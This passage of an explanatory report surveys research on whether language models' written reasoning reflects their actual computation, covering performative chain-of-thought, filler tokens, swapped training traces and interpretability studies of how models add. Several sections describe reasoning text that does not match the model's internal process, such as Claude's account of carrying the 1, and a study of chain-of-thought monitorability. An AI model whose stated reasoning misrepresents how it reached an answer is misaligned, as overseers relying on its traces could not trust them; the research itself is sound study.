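If length is a habit, developers should be able to change it through training without changing how many problems the model solves. Chen and colleagues tried this by training QwQ-32B-Preview on its own correct answers with redundant solutions removed. The model then used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 with the same accuracy.

Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to discourage needless length on questions the model already solved every time. For each such question they calculated

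T = μ + 3σ

where μ is the average length of the model's 32 attempts and σ is the standard deviation. They cut off any attempt that was well over this limit. If one attempt loses its final answer in this way, its score falls from 0 to about −5.6, while each of the other 31 gets about +0.18. The rule affected only around 0.5% of responses, but the researchers also capped every attempt during training at 8,000 tokens, or 4,000 in a stricter version. The table shows the results for two of the models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

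| Model | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, original | 30.0% | 15,498 | 84.0% | 5,483 |
| 1.5 billion, 8,000-token cap | 52.2% | 5,151 | 89.9% | 1,423 |
| 32 billion parameters, original | 72.4% | 10,299 | 94.3% | 3,557 |
| 32 billion, 8,000-token cap | 73.2% | 4,151 | 95.0% | 1,369 |
| 32 billion, 4,000-token cap | 65.3% | 2,622 | 94.5% | 861 |

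The small model became both briefer and more accurate, so its results don't separate the habit of writing at length from the benefits of further training. The larger model is a better test. On MATH-500, its accuracy stayed almost the same while its answers shrank by three quarters. On the harder AIME problems, about 60% of the original length was unnecessary, but accuracy fell by seven points under the stricter cap.

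Most of what the original 32-billion-parameter model wrote on MATH-500 therefore seems to have been habit. If this habit lengthens recalled and worked-out answers equally, the extra length has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out.

However, retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to do in one step what the original had to write out in several. In that case, the original did need some of that text. Stopping the original model's reasoning early would test more directly whether it needed the text.

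*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, between versions of the same model whose training differed only in how strongly it penalized length. Accuracy was often highest at a medium length. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

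They also had each version attempt every problem many times and checked its most common answer. As the average length increased, this answer was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of individual attempts had stopped improving or begun to fall. The extra length was therefore not just padding, although the attempts also became more scattered, so more of them missed the answer the model reached most often.

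## Reasoning text written after the answer is settled

DeepSeek-R1 once had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. It wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times before answering B. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured the model's activations while it wrote this. The activations pointed to B with more than 90% confidence from the first step to the last.

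A reader of the trace would see a roundabout route to B. Models learn in training to write at length, which may explain why the text is there, but this doesn't show whether the answer depended on the text. To test that, researchers have to find out when the model had its answer, or change the text and see whether the answer changes.

### Three ways to tell when a model has its answer

Boppana and colleagues studied R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and they believe its questions mostly require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers used three methods at many points in each trace to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

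One method was a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. The researchers trained it on traces cut off at random points, then tested it on new questions. A simple probe that used one token at a time did hardly better than guessing, so they used one that combines the activations of all the tokens so far.

They also stopped the trace partway, told the model to choose an answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

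Finally, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace up to the same point and report which answer the text had committed to. Gemini could also reply that the text had not committed to an answer, and this option made it less likely to solve the question itself.

If the probe and the forced answers predict the model's final answer well before someone reading its text can, the model has an answer that the text does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. A probe alone would be weak evidence, because it might detect information that the model never uses. Forced answers help because the model itself produces them, though a forced answer may be only a first guess that the model would have checked later.

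### How far the text lags behind

The researchers plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace and compared how steeply the curves rose:

gap = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy|

They calculated this for each twentieth of the trace and took the average. In a simplified example, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the trace, while the reader's rises steadily from 20% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.75, so the gap is 0.65. Here the text gradually reveals an answer that the activations contained almost from the start. If both curves rise together, the gap is close to 0.

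| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, both models often had their answer long before the text showed it. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's probe started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the reader, as expected if the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The result for GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond is less clear, because the gap between probe and reader is about half as large as on MMLU but still far from zero.

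Reasoning text that is performative in one model can be necessary in another. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On MMLU, the probe for the full R1 was accurate almost immediately. The probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, so the small model apparently needed to write before it had an answer.

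Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop models' reasoning early, which they report saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold for stopping. When they stopped R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU, it kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

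Much of the text on MMLU was therefore unnecessary for choosing the right letter. The probe detects an answer whether the model recalled it or worked it out internally while processing the question, so the model may still have reasoned to reach it. Choosing a letter is also easier than writing a valid solution, which might require much of the text that the probe would cut.

### When the trace does change the answer

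Another of R1's MMLU questions asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. At first the probe rated B most likely, which would be the answer in Python 2. After the model had gone through the options, the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the differences between the two versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

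Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every step in R1's MMLU traces that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realization. They then separated out the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

| Kind of step | Share of steps, steadily confident traces | Share of steps, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Realization | 0.4% | 0.9% |
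| Backtracking | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All three | 2.0% | 4.5% |

They conclude that these turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the model's internal belief shifts a lot, and that the turning points reflect genuine uncertainty. If so, a trace in which the model changes direction is quite different from the three passes through the options in the "New World Order" example, and a reader could treat backtracking as a sign that the answer was still open.

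The counts support a weaker version of this. Turning points were 2.25 times as frequent per step in the less confident traces. If traces in both groups were equally long, the less confident group would contain about three quarters of all turning points, rather than nearly all. That group also includes every trace that wasn't steadily confident, even those without a large shift.

A likelihood ratio of 2.25 is still useful evidence, and stronger than length alone, but it comes from one model on one test. The experiment with shuffled traces showed that training can also produce a model that constantly writes "wait" when it has nothing to reconsider.

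The timing of turning points is less consistent. If turning points reflect changes of belief, the two should occur close together, so the researchers checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps of a 20% jump in the probe's confidence. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the jumps, as if writing "wait" led to the change. The results also varied with the size of the window and of the jump. A trace with many turning points is therefore more likely to come from an uncertain model, but a particular "wait" may not mark when the model's belief changed.

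### Exploring after finding a solution

Activations are not always available. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study whose accuracy collapse Kambhampati and Bubeck disagree about, used puzzles for which a program can check every proposed solution. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. Adding disks makes the puzzle harder without changing its rules.

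"The Illusion of Thinking" examines each complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its reasoning traces, recording whether it was correct and how far into the trace it appeared. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. In Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, later solutions tended to be less accurate than earlier ones. With five to seven disks, correct solutions mostly came after wrong ones. With eight or more, the model found almost no correct solutions.

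On the easy puzzles, nothing after the first correct solution was needed to reach the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on these puzzles, or better, with its thinking mode switched off, so it could often solve them without a reasoning trace. But the experiment can't show that the model had settled on its answer. A model that goes on to try wrong solutions may still doubt the correct one, and Shojaee and colleagues had no access to its activations.

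We would expect search to produce the reversal on medium puzzles, because a solver that doesn't know the answer fails before it succeeds. The position of the first correct solution is therefore a useful clue that anyone with access to the trace can check. Failed attempts may have helped the model find that solution if they came before it, but not if they came after.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks newer models don't have the problem Apple found, and he told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit those results. Outsiders can't easily check whether these models still explore wrong solutions after finding a correct one, because OpenAI doesn't publish their raw reasoning traces.

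### Altering one step at a time

Finding out when a model has its answer is one approach. Another is to damage the text and see whether the answer survives. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for individual steps in the traces of eleven models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the trace there, and measured how likely the model was to give the answer it had reached after its full trace. They scored each step as

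score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is the change in that probability when the researchers alter the step but leave everything before it intact. It measures whether the answer depends on the step. S is the change when they have also altered the numbers in all the earlier steps. It measures whether the step can support the answer without those steps.

Suppose a step repeats an earlier calculation as a check. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check might lower the probability of the answer from 98% to 97%, so N is 0.01. With the earlier steps damaged, the probability might be 40% with the correct check and 10% with an altered one, so S is 0.30. The score is 0.155. N alone would suggest that the check did almost nothing, but the model was in fact able to use it. (These numbers are invented.)

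Many steps scored almost zero on both. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, so the low-scoring steps did not all come after the useful ones.

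Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy stayed about the same when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. Deleting a step also removes its tokens, which might help a model even if it ignores the numbers in them. For the low-scoring half, the model needed neither the numbers nor the extra tokens.

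These steps are therefore idle once the trace is complete, because the answer no longer depends on them, but they may have been useful when the model wrote them. In the weights puzzle, the solver tried 50 grams, failed, and later found 40 + 13 + 12. Altering or deleting the failed attempts would not change the final answer, so they would get low scores. But the solver didn't know the answer at the time, and it found the answer by ruling out 50. A low score identifies a detour but doesn't distinguish a dead end in a search from text written after the answer was settled.

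Checks are a better test of whether a written step affects the answer, because they are supposed to catch mistakes. In one trace, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, then wrote "Check" and repeated the calculation. Changing numbers in the check, such as a 1 to a 4, barely affected its answer. In other cases, Zhao and colleagues damaged the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, and some models gave a wrong answer despite the check.

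The researchers could sometimes make a model use such a check. They calculated the average difference between the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations while the model processed the check. In the best case, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers. In the corrected cases, the check had contained what the model needed, but the model hadn't been using it. This is much stronger evidence of idle text than a low score for a failed attempt.

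Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found something similar by classifying 277,534 steps from mathematical traces. After reaching an answer, models mostly just looked over their work and rarely changed anything important. In 62 cases where a model had failed to correct itself, the researchers prompted it to reflect more thoroughly, and it corrected 43. Models can evidently check their work properly, but the checks they write unprompted are often superficial. A language model did most of the classification, and it agreed less well with human experts on the rarer kinds of reflection.

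### Traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University changed what a model learned from, rather than altering its finished traces. They used the same kind of small transformer and mazes as Palod and colleagues' study of trace length. They trained one version on routes alone and another on routes with correct records of an A* search. For a third version, they swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct route but the search record of a different maze.

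They also wrote a program that replays each record and rejects any that contain an illegal step, such as moving through a wall. The table shows the results on 1,000 new mazes of the familiar kind.

| Training data | Correct routes | Valid traces among the correct routes |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Routes with correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Routes with swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |

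The model trained on swapped traces found slightly more correct routes than the one trained on correct traces, although all its traces were invalid. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes, the swapped-trace model reached 99.5% and the other model reached 89.6%. The search in each swapped-trace model's trace had nothing to do with the maze, though to a reader it would look like a long search that ended in a correct route.

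The traces helped the model, since training without them reduced accuracy to 10%, but they didn't need to describe the right maze. The experiment doesn't show why they helped. The model may have used the extra tokens to work on the route without writing that work out, or it may have learned something general about mazes from the traces, which still contained realistic coordinates and moves.

Valmeekam and colleagues also found that models trained only on correct traces sometimes produced correct routes with faulty traces. For a model trained on mazes that can contain loops, 81.1% of the traces that led to correct routes were valid. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct routes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those routes with valid traces fell to 43.4%. The checking program rejects an entire trace for one illegal step, so many of the rejected traces may have been mostly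 right. Even so, the model got worse at describing a valid search as it got better at finding routes.

The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which training on steps from other problems' traces lowered a language model's accuracy. But Li and colleagues replaced individual steps, which broke up the order of the text, while the maze researchers swapped whole traces and kept each one coherent. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that consistency may be what matters. In a version of the maze experiment with fewer training examples, accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower when the training data mixed the two.

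Another difference is that Li and colleagues started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which the steps of a solution usually relate to the problem. The maze model had seen only maze data. Its results show that a transformer can benefit from a trace whose content is irrelevant, but they are weak evidence that R1's traces work this way. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret. They got largely similar results when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned language, though they caution that its unknown earlier training makes these results harder to interpret.

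### Replacing the words with dots

If the content of a trace can be irrelevant, a model might not need words at all. In 2023, researchers replaced the traces of commercial models with rows of full stops and found that these gave no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that small transformers could learn to use such filler tokens, but only with special training on problems whose parts can be worked out in parallel. Larger models later benefited without special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that adding 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions requiring three linked facts.

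In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens during the filler by giving two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, multi-step questions to answer without written reasoning. On small systems of equations, adding dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on other tasks. DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Dots placed before the question did not help on these tasks, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

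The researchers then translated the activations at each dot into the tokens they most resembled. In the addition task, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

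To test whether the answer depended on these activations, Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. One question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93. They copied only the stored activations at the dots from one question into the other. Before the swap, the answer to the question they copied from ranked about 96th among the model's candidate tokens. Afterwards it ranked about 11th, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. The intermediate results at the dots therefore influenced the answer, as genuine reasoning requires, although a reader can't learn those results from the dots themselves.

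A step can therefore contribute to the answer even if its wording doesn't. If a researcher changes the numbers in a sentence and the answer stays the same, the model may still have used those tokens for extra computation. Deleting the sentence, as Zhao and colleagues did, tests for this. But in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stopped improving and eventually fell as the filler grew very long, so the benefit of filler can't explain why a trace would need thousands of extra tokens.

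Models may also come to rely less on written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps when initial training improves their text prediction, and after some changes to their architecture.

Ordinary written steps seem to work differently from filler, though. When DeepSeek V3 solved the same systems of equations by writing out its working, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead of working, the values were spread across the filler and appeared from earlier layers to later ones, much as they did when the model answered immediately. On these problems, at least, the written steps matched what the network was computing at the time.

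## Roundabout computation inside the network

A model that answers without writing any steps can still take a roundabout route inside the network, where readers can't see it. Researchers have found several such routes for addition, which most people would expect a computer to do in the simplest way.

### Adding by rotation

Modular addition works like addition on a clock, where seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to do this on a clock with 113 positions. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network turned the numbers into angles and used trigonometry.

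A clock with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, is enough to show the method. Suppose the problem is 5 + 4, so the answer is 9 − 7 = 2. Each position is w = 360°/7, or about 51.4°, further round than the last. That puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, then combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

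With a = 5 and b = 4, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of 2. Subtracting 7 is unnecessary because a turn of 462.9° ends in the same place as one of 102.9°.

The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It does this at several frequencies, so it also uses circles on which each position is two, three or more times as far round. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 at one frequency, and the totals after adding a second frequency twice as high.

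| Possible answer | One frequency | Two frequencies added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. On a clock with 113 positions, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, which would score 1, from the next-best answers, which would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, which all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

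### How the researchers established the route

Nanda and colleagues found the rotation by looking for repeating patterns in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network's output is a single number, which doesn't suggest rotation. Of the 56 frequencies that could appear in the network's representation of its inputs, only six were strong, and later parts of the network used five of those. The layer had 512 neurons, units that each respond to some pattern in their input, and 433 of them closely followed a single frequency.

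To test whether the network uses the pattern found in its weights, the researchers removed parts of its computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores made the predictions much worse, while keeping only these five reduced the loss (a measure of error) by 70%. When the researchers removed the signals for all five frequencies from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

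The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, which a table of memorized sums could not have done.

However, the network started by memorizing. Nanda and colleagues divide its training into three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, it memorized the training pairs. Between then and epoch 9,400, it built the rotation method but still performed poorly on unseen pairs. It then shed what it had memorized, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

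The network therefore gave the same correct answers to the training pairs by memory early on and by rotation later, so nobody could have told the two methods apart from those answers. Testing the network on unseen pairs also failed to reveal the change for thousands of epochs, but the researchers could track it by removing the five frequencies and measuring how much worse the training answers became.

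### Numbers on a helix

A network trained on one task may have little in common with a language model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar method in three language models, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Answering immediately, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

In these models, numbers lie on something like a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. As a number grows, its representation moves forward along a line and also goes round several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 27 is therefore seven tenths of the way round the 10-circle, which gives its last digit, and at the odd point of the 2-circle. The line and the four circles together take nine values:

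a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the activity for the new number with activity calculated from the helix for the original number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the original sum's answer. Copying the original activity in full raised the score by 8.34, using the helix raised it by 7.21, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result wasn't just due to having a flexible formula.

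GPT-J appears to copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the problem, build the helix for their sum in layers 14 to 18, and turn it into an answer in the later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two helices using the trigonometric identities above, but they could not isolate that step. There is strong evidence that the model represents the sum on a helix, but weaker evidence that it computes the sum by rotation.

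### The sum 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) details how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by parallel paths. It describes the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognize.

On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

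The model's claim to have carried the 1 doesn't match this process. Lindsey and colleagues write that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, while the circuits that do the addition develop separately.

The feature for 6 and 9 reflects recall, much like the addition table that children memorize, but it was not specific to this sum. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. The feature was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, so the model predicted 1995 as the publication year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

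This is good evidence that the model computes with the feature, but the account is partial because Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified copy of the network and then check the results on the original. They get satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. In the Dallas example from the same model, the two-step route through Texas also existed alongside a shortcut that linked Dallas directly to Austin.

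### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as two Llama 3 models, and described a much less orderly process. They found that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules in individual neurons.

For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the numbers in the problem. None of these rules identifies 158 alone, but together they give it the highest score. Of the most important neurons, 91% matched at least one such rule.

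They tested the account by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the correct answer. In Pythia-6.9B, they also switched off 25 neurons in each layer, chosen according to the rules that applied to each problem, and accuracy fell close to zero.

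When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, plenty of rules still applied, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on problems it got right. An exact algorithm should not fail in this way. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorize the sums.

A bag of heuristics can still meet this report's definition of genuine reasoning. "The answer is between 150 and 180" is an intermediate result, and the interventions show that the final answer depends on such results. They change correctly with the problem for some sums but not others, so the same mechanism may meet the definition only on some problems.

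### Comparing the accounts

The helix and the bag of heuristics could be two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 implements a heuristic, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, as position on the 10-circle does. Claude's approximate and exact paths fit either description. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in 2024, with slow waves giving the approximate size of a sum and fast waves handling remainders.

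Questions about the calendar provide the best evidence that the accounts fit together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but that circle was missing from the place where the model combined the two inputs, and a circle for the answer appeared only several layers later. These findings count against the expected method, which is to turn six places round the circle, as Nanda's network might.

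The model was doing ordinary addition. Because August is the eighth month, the model calculated 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 into February. The researchers showed this by copying activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, which made the model answer 14. Across many month questions, this copying produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time (counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month. Copying activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February".

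Much of this work happens in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group computes the position of the sum on its own circle.

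So a single neuron looks like a heuristic, as Nikankin and colleagues described, while a group of neurons produces a point on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would expect. This counts against the idea that the heuristics are unrelated, at least for addition in this model. Unlike Nikankin and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues did not study multiplication or division, and they warn that other models may work differently.

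Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons whether a problem appears as a sum, a line of Python code or a story. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, so the neurons are evidently not tied to one way of writing a sum. But activity from a successful attempt may already contain the answer, so the repair is weaker evidence of how the neurons compute it.

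Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models generally produce answers through many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. To judge whether a model understands addition, they would ask whether it has a sound mechanism, whether it uses that mechanism when it should, and whether that mechanism controls the answer. They think it is a mistake to look for a single mechanism that shows whether the model understands.

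### Longer sums

All of these language-model studies used fairly small numbers. With longer numbers, a model has to write the answer digit by digit from the left, but each digit can depend on a carry from the columns to its right, which the model hasn't written yet.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, and proposes that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so the model would estimate the carry into the hundreds column as 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and round it down to 1. The hundreds digit of the answer, 651, is then 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

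If the true amount is 0.98 and the model estimates it slightly too high, the model will carry a 1 when it shouldn't, and the digit will be one too large. The model's errors clustered near these thresholds. An unusual internal method can therefore be detected from the pattern of mistakes over many sums, but not from any single correct answer.

However, Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could not confirm that Olmo-3-7B uses the carries that probes can read from its activations. Dalton tried two ways of switching a carry between 0 and 1 in sums where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. One produced the predicted answer in 8 of 64 cases for the fully trained model, and the other produced it in none. The interventions may have been in the wrong place, or the model may spread the information too widely for them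 to work. Dalton notes that no published mechanism for addition yet lets researchers change a digit and have the carry update correctly. It is therefore still unclear which method models use for sums with several digits.

The method may even change with the length of the numbers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) predicts accuracy using a formula based on the assumption that a model uses the same method at every length. The formula fitted two models' results on addition but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to follow a specific procedure, the formula fitted its results too.

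### Is the route roundabout for the network?

Whether a step is unnecessary depends on who or what is doing the computation, as it does with written steps. Using cosines to add 5 and 4 seems absurd to a person who can already add, but Nanda's network started with 113 unrelated symbols and nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. The rule "add, then subtract 113 if necessary" is short only for someone who already knows the order of the numbers, how to add them and how to compare the total with 113.

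The network's obvious alternative to rotation was the table of answers it had begun to memorize, but rotation needed less total weight, and training penalized large weights. Nanda and colleagues found that without this penalty or something similar, the network did not move on from memorizing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a later proof that rotation maximizes the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer.

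Similar methods appear in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers also learned repeating features and combined them using trigonometric identities. This suggests that the method suits neural networks in general, although different training settings can lead a small transformer to learn a different mechanism for the same task.

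Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar case for the helix. A language model could in principle add two numbers more simply, by adding lengths along a line as a slide rule does. But small errors in the lengths would give wrong answers, and their preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it worked this way. They point out that decimal digits are also a set of repeating patterns, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. People accept the extra complexity of digits for the same reason, to get exact answers.

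A method can look complicated only because researchers describe it badly. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from analysing multiplication with a tool designed for addition. The network was turning multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 and 6 have the same remainders as 3² and 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6. Described this way, the network's method is about as simple as rotation.

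The calendar questions are a better candidate for a route that is roundabout even for the network. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle, but it adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month, and the conversion causes mistakes. Most of its errors within a single cycle came from questions that pass the end of the year. When asked for the month twenty months after October, it could get the correct sum, 30, and still give the wrong month. Rotating around the circle would avoid the conversion, but the model can't reliably do arithmetic modulo 12 even when asked to directly. The same neurons also add hours, weekdays and ordinary numbers, so by taking the detour the model may not need to learn a separate method for every kind of cycle.

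## Short correct solutions: planning ahead and taking shortcuts

A short correct solution is no easier to interpret than a long one. The model may have worked out which steps the answer needs and written only those, or it may have remembered the whole solution. It may also have skipped the inference needed to establish the answer and still been right.

### Knowing what to leave out

Suppose a solver is given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and has to find Y. The shortest solution is to calculate X = 5 and then Y = 7, without calculating E. It is easy to see that E is irrelevant when there are only three quantities, but with thirty, the solver has to trace back from the question through everything the answer depends on. If it doesn't do this before it starts writing, it will sometimes calculate quantities it doesn't need.

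In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues tested whether a small model could do this. They trained a network of about 100 million parameters, built much like OpenAI's GPT-2, only on computer-generated word problems. One problem lists, in random order, relationships between the numbers of classrooms and backpacks at two schools, and the model must work out how many backpacks Central High has. The shortest solution calculates six quantities and leaves out the other school. All the arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small.

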